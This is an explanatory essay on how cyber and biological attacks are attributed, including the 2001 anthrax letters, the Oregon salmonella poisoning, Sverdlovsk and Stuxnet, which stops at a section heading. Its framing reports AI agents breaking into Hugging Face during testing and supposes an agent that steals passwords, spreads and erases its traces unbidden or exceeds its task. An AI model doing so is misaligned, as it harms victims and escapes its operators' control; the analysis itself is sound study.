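# Attribution delays after cyber and biological attacks, and what they imply for harm caused by AI systems

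## What it means to attribute an attack, and where the time goes

Attribution is the work of establishing who or what carried out an attack, and on whose orders, if anyone's. Detectives do it after a murder, security companies and intelligence agencies after a break-in to a computer network, and laboratories after a disease outbreak that someone may have started on purpose. It can take days or years, and in the meantime people sometimes suspect an innocent person, as they did after the anthrax letters of 2001. AI systems can now be attackers too. In July 2026, AI agents (AI models connected to tools so that they can take many steps on their own) broke into the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. If an AI system did serious harm that nobody had told it to do, how long would it take to establish that, and whom would people blame until then?

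Most of what we know about attribution comes from attacks that people ordered. These attacks show that "who did it?" can mean many different things.

### The questions inside "who did it?"

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which an intruder takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen and member of a Russian crime group, is controlling her computer from Greece. The head of the group is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Over dinner two weeks earlier, the officer told his friend that some activity at a facility in San Francisco was giving him trouble, but neither man mentioned hacking.

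These are all the facts, and it is still unclear who is responsible. The machines are Karen's and the one in Greece, and George handled them. Whether anybody ordered the attack depends on how a government interprets that dinner, and Lin thinks one could plausibly blame Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. More forensic work would not help, because there is no agreed rule about what makes a party responsible.

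After a biological attack, investigators face similar questions about which strain was used, which flask it came from, who had access to that flask, and who sent that person. In both fields, they must separately establish whether anyone intended the harm. Robert Morris released one of the first internet worms in 1988 to measure the size of the network, but a bug in the way it spread made it highly disruptive, as Egloff and Smeets (2021) recount in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*. An investigator could have known for certain that Morris wrote the worm and still have been wrong about his intent.

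These questions need different evidence, which is the main idea of the "Q Model" that Rid and Buchanan (2014) set out in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*. At the tactical level, analysts ask how the intruder got in. They can often answer from the victim's own machines, using network addresses, copies of the malicious program and records of the intruder's commands. At the operational level, they ask how much preparation the operation took, what the intruder had to know about the target beforehand, and whether it belongs to a longer campaign. They compare the case with older ones, looking for familiar tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the habits and tools by which analysts recognise a known group. At the strategic level, they ask who is responsible and why, and the victim's computers contain very little about that. Attack code rarely reveals a motive, as Rid and Buchanan remark, but an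 intercepted phone call between the people who ordered the operation might.

Certainty tends to fall as the questions get more political. Investigators can raise it by adding other kinds of intelligence, as they did for Moonlight Maze, a long series of intrusions into US government networks that came to light in 1998. The FBI was overwhelmed at first. Defense Department staff joined in early 1999 and added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. According to Rid and Buchanan, the investigators needed that material to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

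The levels also affect each other. A political suspicion can come first and shape how analysts read the technical traces. Some of those traces, such as a computer's language settings or an intruder's working hours, are easy to fake. An attacker who plants them to shift blame onto someone else is running a false flag.

### Five dates

How long attribution took depends on which two dates one compares. Five dates matter, and a hypothetical case shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a software company is running an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network through a supplier's account.

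| Date | In the invented case | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| The attack begins | 1 March | 0 |
| The victim notices | 10 April | 40 |
| Investigators privately identify the author | 9 June | 100 |
| Someone names the author publicly | 17 September | 200 |
| Independent evidence confirms or disputes the name | 15 January | 320 |

The attribution delay, the time from the start of an attack to a credible identification of the attacker, is 100 days in this example. The hospital's director, who counts from the morning the files went missing, would say 60. The delay is 200 days for the public and 320 for anyone who does not take officials at their word. Suppose also that on 20 April a government official blamed a foreign intelligence service, because someone had logged in to the supplier's account from an address in that service's country. A researcher who measures the delay from discovery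 to the first public accusation would record ten days and the wrong culprit.

For most of the time before an attack is discovered, nobody is looking for it. Investigations usually begin when a system misbehaves, and Lin points out that the clues may surface only long after the attack. If there is no obvious damage, the victim may never investigate properly.

After discovery, routine legal and technical obstacles slow the work. To trace the attack from San Francisco to Karen, investigators need a subpoena to make her internet provider identify the customer who was using a certain IP address at a certain hour. The provider may keep such records only briefly, or many customers may share the address. The investigators then need a warrant for her computer, and if she lives in Brazil, they may also need permission from the Brazilian authorities. All these steps establish only one link in the chain.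 Lin estimates that attribution may take weeks or months even when skilled people are available, and says the difficulty is getting an answer that is both prompt and high-confidence. Rid and Buchanan similarly argue that attribution gets worse as analysts have less time, and that in a serious crisis political events may move faster than the analysts can work.

Once a government knows who carried out an attack, whether and when to say so is a political choice. Egloff and Smeets describe three options: tell the public, tell the adversary in private, or keep the knowledge among officials and partners. A government may prefer to stay silent because a public accusation can reveal how it identified the attacker, and may warn off an intruder whom an allied agency is still watching. But governments do not always control when an attribution becomes public, since companies and journalists investigate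 too. The security company Mandiant publicly tied a Chinese army unit to a spying campaign in February 2013, some seven years after the campaign began. The US Justice Department indicted five officers of that unit in May 2014, fifteen months after Mandiant's report, and published less technical detail than the company had.

An attribution may never be confirmed. After hackers stole material from the Democratic National Committee in 2016, private security firms blamed Russian intelligence, and the US government followed with a joint statement on 7 October. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes that the statement contained no evidence for its conclusion. Accused governments use such gaps to dispute the accusation. When NATO members blamed China for the intrusions into Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, a Chinese spokesperson replied that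 the technical details did not form a complete chain of evidence. Kuehn, Decker and Rauhut (2023) observe in *Whodunit in Cyberspace* that states share no standard of proof for settling such disputes.

### Technical, political and legal attribution

Disputes over attribution are difficult partly because the parties often use the word for different tasks. Technical attribution links an attack to particular machines, tools and known groups. Political attribution is a government's judgment that some party is responsible, together with its decision about what to do with that judgment. Legal attribution determines whether a legal rule assigns the act to a person or a state, and whether the proof meets the standard that rule requires.

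The indictment of the five Chinese officers is an example of legal attribution. It has fifty-six pages, with a photograph and a list of aliases for each defendant, and *Attribution by Indictment* includes Chinese authorities and would-be hackers among the indictment's intended readers. To convict the five, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court beyond reasonable doubt, but a president deciding on sanctions would not have to meet that standard. Lin describes the standard for national security decisions as reasonableness in light of everything known, including secret material that no court would see.

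Officials state a level of confidence instead of offering legal proof. In the US intelligence guidelines that Lin quotes, high confidence generally means that a judgment rests on high-quality information, or that the nature of the question allows a solid answer, though the judgment may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is doubtful or fragmentary, or that analysts have serious concerns about its sources. These definitions contain no percentages. Private analysts have borrowed the scale. Sophos's *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adds that high confidence indicates few gaps in the intelligence.

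Public attributions tend to omit caveats about confidence. Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, acknowledged that complete confidence is hard to reach, yet described an attribution made from the White House podium as "100 percent", according to SC Magazine's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that governments stated a confidence level in only a few instances. This omission matters because a confidence level applies to one particular claim. Investigators could have high confidence that an attack came from a certain company's servers but low confidence about whether anyone there intended it, and a headline would give only the company's name.

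### When nobody gave the order

We would expect that last combination from some attacks by AI systems. In a human-directed AI attack, a person orders the attack and an AI system carries out some or all of it. There is still a culprit of the usual sort to find, and the AI system is closer to a tool, like George's keyboard, than to the culprit. An undirected AI attack is one that no person ordered or intended.

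The line between them can be unclear. An operator (the person or organisation running the AI system) might ask an agent to find out what a competitor charges, and the agent might steal a password to do so. Lin describes the human version, in which a subordinate does something he takes to be in the spirit of his leader's wishes and the leader thinks he went too far. Lin concludes that it is then unclear how responsibility is shared between them. The agent's break-in counts as undirected because nobody asked for it, but the operator may well have been careless, and so may the developer (the organisation that trained the model, which could be a different company).

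Ordinary investigations are poorly suited to finding that nobody ordered an attack. On Lin's account, attribution has to separate deliberate harm from accident, and investigators normally look for a culprit once they have decided the harm was deliberate. They often presume that it was, because the behaviour looks so much like something a person did on purpose. Lin allows that the perpetrator could be a program running autonomously, but one that "someone" had set to run. If an AI agent stole passwords, moved from machine to machine and deleted its traces without anyone directing it, investigators would rule out an accident early, with good reason. They would then spend their time trying to find out who sent it, although nobody had.

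They might find one anyway. A standard clue is who benefits, and nearly any damaging attack benefits somebody. Other rules of thumb could mislead in the same direction. Rid and Buchanan report that bureaucratic organisations with experienced staff make fewer typing errors than lone activists, and by that measure an AI agent that types flawless commands resembles a state service. They also show how analysts trace a nickname to a person and then to an organisation. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the handle "cpyy" to a man named Chen Ping, and then used Chen's online photo album to find the Chinese army building where he apparently worked. An AI agent has no personal photos to link it to an organisation, and without such a link investigators can fall back on prejudice. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who find that local Shia activists carried out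 an attack and assume, beyond the evidence, that Iran directed them.

All of this extrapolates from attacks by people and could be too pessimistic. An AI agent may leave far better records than a human attacker does. An operator or developer that logs the agent's instructions and commands could learn in an afternoon what outsiders would need months to reconstruct, but it would have to check the log and tell someone what it found.

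Others would also have to be convinced that nobody ordered the attack. Lin gives a useful parallel, in which a warship of the imaginary state of Elbonia fires a missile at an American ship, and Elbonia claims that the captain acted without orders. Because states answer for their armed forces, Elbonia has to prove this, for instance by handing over the captain's orders and the ship's radio traffic, or by letting the Americans question the crew. A company or government whose AI system had attacked someone would be in a similar position, and would have to rely on the system's logs as evidence. Suspicion would be reasonable, because a government that had ordered the attack would also deny ordering it. Investigators can therefore go wrong by accepting the claim as well as by dismissing it.

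### Which responses need a culprit

Much of the response to an attack can go ahead before anyone knows who was responsible. Containment means stopping an attack and closing the way in, and for that the victim needs to know which machine or account is doing the damage. In Lin's example, the administrator in San Francisco whose files are disappearing has to cut off the computer in Arkansas, and he can do that without knowing whether Karen is innocent. If the technicians in the invented hospital close the supplier's account on 12 April, they do so 58 days before anyone knows who was behind the break-in. Doctors facing a deliberate outbreak need to identify the germ and the drugs that work against it, but they can treat the sick without knowing who released it.

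An arrest requires a named person, and the police may take years to find one. Sanctions and military retaliation require knowing which party was behind the attack, and Lin expects governments to want more confidence when the response is more severe or the suspect more powerful. But leaders often have to act on low or moderate confidence, and they are likely to accept more doubt than they would prefer when staying silent would do harm. A long delay also weakens the legal claim that a forceful response is self-defence.

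Shutting down an AI model falls between these groups. Like containment, it is meant to stop the harm, but it requires knowing which model is responsible and who is running it. That requirement matters less with human attackers, because exposure alone can make them pause. According to Rid and Buchanan, the Chinese unit's activity stopped for 41 days after Mandiant's report and stayed below its usual level until nearly 160 days after the report. An agent that nobody is directing has no superior who might read such a report and call it off. A victim who blocks the agent protects only one network, and if officials have wrongly blamed a rival state, sanctions against that state will leave the agent running.

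## The 2001 anthrax letters and earlier biological attacks

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. Nearly seven years later, the US government publicly blamed Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory. He had died of an overdose on 29 July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court heard the case.

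Two documents contain most of what the public knows about the investigation. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the case against Ivins. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI requested, examines the science behind that case.

| Date | Event | Time since the first postmark |
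|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2001 | The first letters enter the post | 0 |
| 4 October 2001 | Florida officials announce a case of anthrax | 16 days |
| November 2007 to summer 2008 | Investigators search Ivins's home, then prepare to charge him | 6 to 7 years |
| August 2008 | Officials publicly name Ivins | almost 7 years |
| February 2011 | The Council finds that the science alone cannot establish where the spores came from | over 9 years |

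The Justice Department formally closed the case between the last two dates, on 19 February 2010.

### Noticing the attack

The first victims had anthrax of the skin, which their doctors mistook for spider bites or other common complaints. Doctors recognised the disease partly by luck, because Robert Stevens, a photo editor at a Florida publishing company, and his colleague Ernesto Blanco happened to go to the same hospital with what looked like pneumonia. The hospital's doctors identified anthrax in Stevens on 3 October, and he died two days later.

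Even then, investigators did not know about the letters. The FBI recovered the first one, addressed to the NBC newsreader Tom Brokaw, on 12 October, 24 days after its postmark. By then the sender had posted two more, to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, postmarked 9 October, five days after the announcement in Florida. According to the National Research Council, these went through the Brentwood sorting centre in Washington, also on 12 October. An aide opened Daschle's letter on the 15th. Officials closed Brentwood on the 21st, after doctors had diagnosed anthrax in a worker there. One Brentwood worker died that day and another the next.

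This delay of a few weeks appears to have caused more deaths than the years of investigation that followed, because the letters stopped. Once officials understood what was happening, they closed buildings and offered antibiotics, which about 32,000 people started taking.

### Suspicion of Iraq and al-Qaeda

All four recovered letters bore the date 09-11-01 and included the words "Allah is great". If the Justice Department is right about Ivins, this was a crude false flag, and it had an effect for some weeks. President Bush said on 15 October 2001 that there might be a link to Osama bin Laden, but conceded he had no hard evidence. Later that month ABC News reported that tests had found an additive associated with Iraq's weapons programme, which the White House denied.

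Officials moved away from the suspicion but never formally retracted it. On 9 November the FBI published a profile describing the likely sender as a lone man. On 17 December, nine weeks after Bush's remark, the president's spokesman, Ari Fleischer, said the source increasingly looked domestic.

A scientific mistake took much longer to correct. An early examination found silicon in the spores, a possible sign that someone had treated them to spread more easily, as a state weapons programme might. Peter Jahrling, a scientist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), where Ivins also worked, said publicly in late 2001 that the spores had been weaponised. Sandia National Laboratories later found that the silicon was inside the spores, which had taken it up as they grew. Jahrling withdrew his statement in September 2008, telling the *Los Angeles Times*, "I believe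 I made an honest mistake."

Investigators kept an open mind for years. The Justice Department says they did not know at first whether a state, a terrorist group or an individual was responsible, and that they interviewed witnesses on six continents. They found no link between al-Qaeda and the letters. The Department describes 18 of the people they looked into before the genetic work produced leads. Seven were foreign or had alleged ties to al-Qaeda, and another was a scientist who had died more than a year before the letters were sent. Investigators eventually excluded all 18.

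The public record leaves one foreign lead unresolved. The FBI and intelligence agencies took samples at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. Tests on some of the samples found inconsistent signs of DNA from the strain in the letters, but nobody could grow the bacterium from them. The National Research Council learned of this only at the end of its study and recommended a review of the classified material.

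It is hard to say what harm the early suspicion of Iraq did. When Secretary of State Colin Powell argued the case against Iraq at the United Nations in February 2003, he described the damage that a teaspoon of anthrax in an envelope had done in 2001. He did not claim that Iraq had sent it, but the investigation was still open, and his audience had earlier heard that Iraq might be responsible.

### Steven Hatfill

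On 6 August 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called Steven Hatfill a "person of interest". Hatfill had worked from 1997 to 1999 at USAMRIID, where he had access to the strain of anthrax in the letters. Eight people had given his name to the FBI in the first four months.

Much of what investigators learned about him looked incriminating. He had boasted to colleagues that he knew how to weaponise anthrax. He had commissioned a report on the effects of sending it by post, and his presentations on bioterrorism included a scenario of such an attack. He had also refilled a prescription for Cipro, the only drug then approved for inhalational anthrax, two days before each mailing.

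The Justice Department eventually concluded that Hatfill had taken the Cipro at least partly for a persistent sinus and bronchial infection, and that such presentations were common in biodefence. A plastic container that searchers had found in a pond near Frederick, Maryland, could arguably have been adapted for filling the envelopes, but no evidence linked it to Hatfill. In June 2003 the FBI drained a pond in Frederick and found nothing suspicious.

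Coincidences like these become likely when investigators look at enough people. The task force made preliminary investigations of 1,040 people and looked at more than 400 of them in depth. If, for illustration, one innocent scientist in a hundred had an equally suspicious combination of prescriptions and remarks, about ten of the 1,040 would have looked as guilty as Hatfill did. Investigators also found innocent matches when they searched the web logs of the targets' sites, which covered 234,827 internet addresses, for visitors who had viewed all the relevant contact pages before the letters were postmarked. Two addresses matched, and both belonged to web crawlers, programs that copy pages for search engines.

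The Department maintains that its interest in Hatfill did not delay the rest of the investigation, because the task force always had enough people to follow several leads at once. That is plausible for the laboratory work, which outside scientists were doing, but the Department is judging its own conduct. Hatfill sued Ashcroft and other officials in August 2003. The government settled with him for $5.82 million in June 2008 and officially cleared him on 8 August, six years and two days after Ashcroft had named him. By the Department's account, it excluded him mainly because of the genetic evidence, which was complete by early 2007. He therefore remained under public suspicion for well over a year after the laboratories had finished.

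### From the spores to a flask

That genetic evidence began with identifying the anthrax in the letters as the Ames strain, which scientists have isolated from nature only once, from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The Justice Department counted 15 American laboratories and three foreign ones that had it. Identifying the strain ruled out most of the world's laboratories but could not distinguish among those 18. Rasko, Worsham and colleagues explain in *Bacillus anthracis comparative genome analysis in support of the Amerithrax investigation* that the methods available before 2001 compared only a small part of a microbe's genome.

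By late November 2001, a technician growing bacteria from the letters had noticed that a small percentage of the colonies had a different texture and colour. If mutations caused these differences, the letters contained a mixture of ordinary Ames bacteria and a few mutants, and investigators could look for a laboratory stock with the same mixture. Many scientists doubted that this would work, and one expert later called the idea "Star Wars stuff". No test for such mutations in anthrax existed at the time.

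From May 2002, the Institute for Genomic Research, an outside laboratory, compared the genomes of the mutants with that of the original Ames strain. Scientists chose four mutations, labelled A1, A3, D and E, and other laboratories developed a test for each. The tests showed whether a sample contained a mutation but did not measure how common it was.

The FBI also needed samples to test. In February 2002 it subpoenaed 16 American laboratories for a sample of every Ames stock they held and sent instructions for taking the samples. Agents searched three other sites, and two foreign laboratories sent samples voluntarily. The collection grew to 1,070 samples, of which 1,059 could be tested.

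Most samples contained none of the four mutations. Fifty had one mutation, two had three, and eight had all four. Investigators used laboratory records to trace all eight to a single flask at USAMRIID, labelled RMR-1029. Ivins had made the flask's spore stock in 1997 by pooling about 35 batches from two Army sites, which probably explains why it held several kinds of mutant. The first results had pointed to the flask in the spring of 2005, but the laboratories had not yet tested the collection for D and E. They finished those tests in early 2007, more than five years after the technician noticed the odd colonies.

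The investigators depended on these natural mutations because nobody had genetically engineered the spores. Machine-learning methods that trace engineered DNA to its designer therefore could not have helped.

### From the flask to a person

Even a perfect match to the flask, RMR-1029, would not have shown who took spores from it or when. The spores in the letters also did not come directly from the flask. The National Research Council notes that if they derived from RMR-1029 at all, someone must have used a sample to grow new spores, possibly later and somewhere else.

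Many people could have obtained a sample. In September and October 2001, the period that interested investigators most, 14 people had access to the rooms that housed the flask. But someone could have taken spores earlier. Since October 1997, 131 people had had access to the high-containment rooms in that building, and 246 to similar rooms in a second building, where Ivins sometimes sent small amounts for experiments. Some people are probably on both lists. Another 42 had entered a laboratory at a Midwestern company that received some of the spores. Investigators also found 14 withdrawals from the flask that Ivins had not recorded.

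The task force had to narrow this list by ordinary detective work. At the Midwestern company, 37 of the 42 people had worked full shifts on both 17 and 18 September, which left no time for the 16-hour round trip to the mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey. One of the others was on leave, and the Justice Department judged that the remaining four, all animal handlers, lacked the skill.

Ivins stood out because of when he worked. Door records show that he spent less than nine hours in the high-containment rooms outside normal working hours between January and July 2001, but more than 31 in September and 16 in October, before returning to his usual pattern. He was alone there on the three evenings before the first mailing period began and on several evenings before the second. When asked why, he said he had wanted to get away from a difficult home life. The Department also says that his vaccine programme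 was failing before the attacks and revived after them, and that he had a history of posting letters under false names from distant post offices.

None of this evidence placed Ivins at the mailbox. Investigators found no fingerprints on the envelopes, and the fibres on them matched nothing from their searches. A trace of human DNA on Leahy's envelope came from an FBI technician. In KUNC's *FBI Faulted For Overstating Science In Anthrax Case*, the science journalist Joe Palca describes the case as largely circumstantial and notes that nobody reported seeing Ivins prepare or post the letters.

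Some of this evidence also resembles the evidence against Hatfill, who had the access, the expertise and an awkward coincidence of dates. What most clearly separated the two men was the flask, because Hatfill had never had access to the rooms where it was kept. The Department's case against Ivins therefore depended heavily on the flask, though it also had his hours and his conduct to go on. (Hatfill's innocence does not depend on it, since investigators never found anything that tied him to the letters.)

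### The reviews of the science

The Justice Department had written that investigators "conclusively identified" RMR-1029 as the parent of the spores in the letters. The National Research Council found that the genetic results were "consistent with" that conclusion but did not demonstrate it. The Council grades evidence, from weakest to strongest, as consistent with an association, suggesting one, indicating one or demonstrating one. "Consistent with" means that the data can neither confirm the link nor rule it out.

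The Council had doubts partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another stock, a possibility investigators had not examined rigorously. It also thought scientists should have checked material from all four letters for all four mutations.

Other doubts concerned the collection of samples. Eight of the 1,059 samples matched the letters, but this proportion does not show how likely an Ames stock was to match by chance, because all eight came from one source and other families of stocks might have supplied many samples or none. The National Research Council points out that this makes it impossible to say how common a combination of mutations was among Ames stocks in general. No one could be sure that the collection included every stock. Laboratories had sent duplicates of their samples, but the FBI had only one of each pair tested and kept the other in storage.

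The FBI also relied on laboratories to sample their own stocks, including the laboratory where Ivins, its eventual suspect, worked. In 2002 Ivins supplied a sample, supposedly from the flask RMR-1029, that contained none of the four mutations. The Justice Department took this as a sign of guilt, arguing that a sample properly taken from the flask could not have missed all four. The Council thought the genetic evidence for this argument was weaker than the Department had claimed. If an AI company came under suspicion, investigators who relied on it for logs would likewise be getting evidence from a suspect.

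The Council's finding on time and skill bears more directly on Ivins. It saw no scientific basis for estimating accurately how long the preparation took, and gave a range from two or three days to several months. It could also say little about the skills needed. The Department had cleared Ivins's colleagues partly because none of them had spent long enough alone in the laboratory, and it treated his September evenings there as evidence against him. Both inferences are weaker if the work could have taken months or happened elsewhere. They still carry some weight, because he never gave a work-related reason for those hours.

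The Justice Department replied that science had provided leads, and that the whole investigation, including evidence the Council had not reviewed, had identified Ivins. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the Council cleared him, which it did not try to do, but it is less convincing as a defence of the 2010 summary. In the final years, investigators concentrated on people with access to RMR-1029, so if the link to the flask is uncertain, the list of people to rule out grows again. The Department had already investigated many others with access to the Ames strain, but had stopped treating them as the main candidates.

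Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), re-examined the tests in *Anthrax* (2014) and found them generally scientifically valid, although one of the four contractors had skipped a step for checking whether its test was accurate enough for the job. The GAO also found that the FBI had not controlled the sampling rigorously, had not measured the uncertainty in its results, and did not fully understand how the mutations arise. The GAO took no position on who was guilty. The FBI accepted its recommendations and later created a post for a senior statistician.

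In intelligence analysts' terms, these reviews seem to justify high confidence in the identification of the strain and perhaps moderate confidence in that of the flask. The case against Ivins may well be right, but it rests largely on evidence that neither reviewing body examined.

### Salmonella in Oregon, 1984

Unlike the scientists studying the anthrax letters, those who investigated an earlier attack in Oregon did not know that they were dealing with a crime. In September and October 1984, 751 people caught salmonella in and around the small town of The Dalles. *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination of Restaurant Salad Bars* (Török et al., 1997) describes how health officials soon connected the illness to restaurants, especially their salad bars.

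The officials considered sabotage but thought it unlikely, since nobody had claimed responsibility or made any demands. They concluded that restaurant workers had probably contaminated the food by accident. That was a reasonable guess, because careless food handling causes a great many outbreaks and many of the workers were ill themselves. (The workers had also been eating the food.)

Some local people suspected the followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, an Indian guru whose commune was in a bitter dispute with the county. In February 1985 Congressman James Weaver accused them in a speech in the House of Representatives. He was right, but he had no direct proof, and the accusation was easy to dismiss as hostility towards an unpopular sect. The decisive step came in September 1985, about a year after the first illnesses, when Rajneesh publicly accused his former secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, and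 other former aides of a series of crimes, including the poisoning.

Police then searched the commune and found in its laboratory a salmonella strain that tests could not distinguish from the one in the outbreak. Members had been testing a way to keep voters at home during the county election that November. Sheela and another member later pleaded guilty. The laboratory work was quick because investigators already knew to search the commune, whereas in the anthrax case they had hoped to use laboratory work to find out where to search.

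### The Sverdlovsk outbreak, 1979

At least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in the spring of 1979, after spores accidentally escaped from a military microbiology facility. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and it took more than a decade to establish publicly what had happened.

Foreign governments suspected the facility much sooner. By March 1980, less than a year after the deaths, the United States was asking Moscow about the outbreak. Its agencies came to believe that the facility had released the spores, but they could not prove it from outside the Soviet Union. The Soviet account was plausible because people do catch anthrax from infected animals, and some American scientists accepted it after Soviet doctors presented it to them.

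President Boris Yeltsin conceded in May 1992 that the military had been responsible. Meselson and colleagues (1994) then supplied independent evidence in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They visited the city, interviewed survivors and victims' relatives, and worked out where the victims had been during the day around the start of April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the facility, and farm animals had died further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people began falling ill. Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases followed the path of the wind.

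This took 15 years, although the method needed little more than a map, interviews and a weather record. The investigators lacked access because the government responsible for the accident controlled the city and had confiscated hospital records. Of the three cases, Sverdlovsk is the closest to an undirected AI attack, because nobody ordered the harm. The organisation best placed to explain it also had good reasons to keep quiet.

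### Which step was slow

In Oregon, the slow step was recognising that the outbreak was deliberate, which took about a year. In Sverdlovsk, outsiders suspected a human cause fairly early, but the Soviet government kept them away from the evidence. In the anthrax letters case, officials took 16 days to find the disease and another eight to recover a letter. Laboratories then took more than five years to trace the anthrax to the flask. Linking the flask to Ivins took at least another year, and people still dispute that link.

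Better technology would shorten only some of these delays. The National Research Council criticised how long scientists took to develop and validate the mutation tests, and noted that faster DNA sequencing had become available in the later years of the investigation. A laboratory today could probably compare the genomes much sooner, but it would still need samples from the right flask and an accurate record of who had opened it.

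## Stuxnet, NotPetya and SolarWinds

After a cyberattack, investigators usually have a copy of the malicious program, because it is still on the victims' computers. Security companies worked out what the programs in these three attacks did within days or months, much faster than laboratories could trace the anthrax to a flask. But they could not tell from the code alone who had ordered the attacks, and two of the attacks went undetected for long periods.

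### Sabotage that looked like bad engineering

Stuxnet was a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that sabotaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at its Natanz plant. The fullest account of its origin is *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a *New York Times* report based on interviews with unnamed American, European and Israeli officials. They said the United States and Israel built the worm together in a secret programme, code-named Olympic Games, that began in 2006.

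Centrifuges at Natanz first spun out of control in 2008. The worm had spent weeks recording normal readings, and during an attack it sent the control room signals that everything was fine. One of the planners told Sanger the aim was for the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. This seems to have worked. The Iranians dismissed staff and shut down whole banks of 164 machines when a few failed. Eventually they trusted their instruments so little that they posted people inside the plant to report by radio what they could see. If the participants are telling the truth, Iranian engineers were the first people blamed for the damage Stuxnet caused. The participants did, however, have every reason to make their scheme sound clever.

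Outsiders did not suspect sabotage either. In January 2010, international inspectors at Natanz saw centrifuges failing at an unprecedented rate and did not know why, according to *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World’s First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Kim Zetter. The next month, the *Washington Post* reported that equipment failures were holding back Iran's enrichment work, according to a summary by Ploughshares Fund, *Iranian Technical Difficulties Raise Questions About Enrichment Capabilities* (2010).

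Equipment failure was a sensible guess, because this model of centrifuge broke often. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, cite officials who put the normal failure rate at up to ten percent a year. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009, so ordinary wear could break up to about 870 a year. Iran replaced about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010, probably within three months. A bad batch of parts could also have caused that many failures. Albright and colleagues still could not rule this out in December 2010, six months after the worm was discovered, although they thought it odd that the machines had run for so long before failing. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, which made the damage harder to see.

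The Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. By then the worm had spread far beyond Natanz, which its makers had not intended. American officials blamed a programming error that let it move to an engineer's computer and from there onto the internet. This accident ended about two years of secrecy. Someone had submitted an early version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but analysts did not recognise it as Stuxnet until years later.

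Once the worm was discovered, companies could act against it without knowing who had made it. By 22 July 2010, they had revoked the two stolen certificates (digital credentials that make Windows trust a program) that its makers had used to sign it. On 2 August, 46 days after VirusBlokAda's report, Microsoft fixed the flaw that let the worm spread from USB sticks.

### What analysts could learn from Stuxnet's code

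Investigators learned a lot about the target from the code. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) explain in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* that each copy of the worm contained a list of the computers it had passed through. They and their colleagues at the security company Symantec collected 3,280 copies and used these lists to trace some 12,000 infections back to ten original ones, at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran.

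Stuxnet attacked only certain industrial equipment, whose settings suggested what that equipment was for. Albright and colleagues point out that the code contained a normal motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, and officials who followed Iran's programme said the Natanz centrifuges were meant to run at 1,064 or 1,065 hertz. One attack pushed the motors towards 1,410 hertz, at which the rotors would probably fly apart. Stuxnet's makers also seem to have known which devices controlled the motors at Natanz, although even the international inspectors had not been able to find this out.

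Symantec could describe Stuxnet's makers but could not identify them. It estimated that the work might have taken five to ten core developers six months, plus testers and managers. The makers had used four flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. The two companies whose certificates they had stolen were close to each other, so someone may have entered both buildings. The makers probably also had plans of the target and a replica of its equipment to test the worm on.

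Few organisations could do all this, and even fewer wanted to break Iranian centrifuges, so analysts had long suspected the United States and Israel, as ProPublica noted in 2012. This was a good inference, but it relied on motive and ability, and another country that was hostile to Iran and had a good laboratory would have fitted the evidence almost as well.

Two details seemed to identify the authors more directly. The worm would not infect a computer if it found the number 19790509 in a certain setting. Read as a date, this is 9 May 1979, when a firing squad in Tehran executed Habib Elghanian, a Jewish businessman. The programmers had also left the word "myrtus" in the name of a folder. It resembles "myrtle", and the Hebrew word for myrtle is the original name of Esther, the biblical queen who foils a plan to massacre the Jews of Persia. It could equally stand for "my RTUs", or remote terminal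 units, a kind of industrial controller.

Symantec reported these readings but warned against drawing conclusions from them, since attackers would want to implicate someone else. The warning was right even if Israel was involved, as Sanger's sources say, because a country that wanted to frame Israel would have left the same clues.

Analysts can sometimes link one anonymous attack to another without identifying who was behind them. Network Computing reported that by 2012 experts had compared Stuxnet with a spying program called Flame and believed that the same sponsor had ordered both from different developers. But Sanger wrote in June 2012 that forensic work on Stuxnet had reached no conclusion about who was responsible.

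### Two governments that never admitted it

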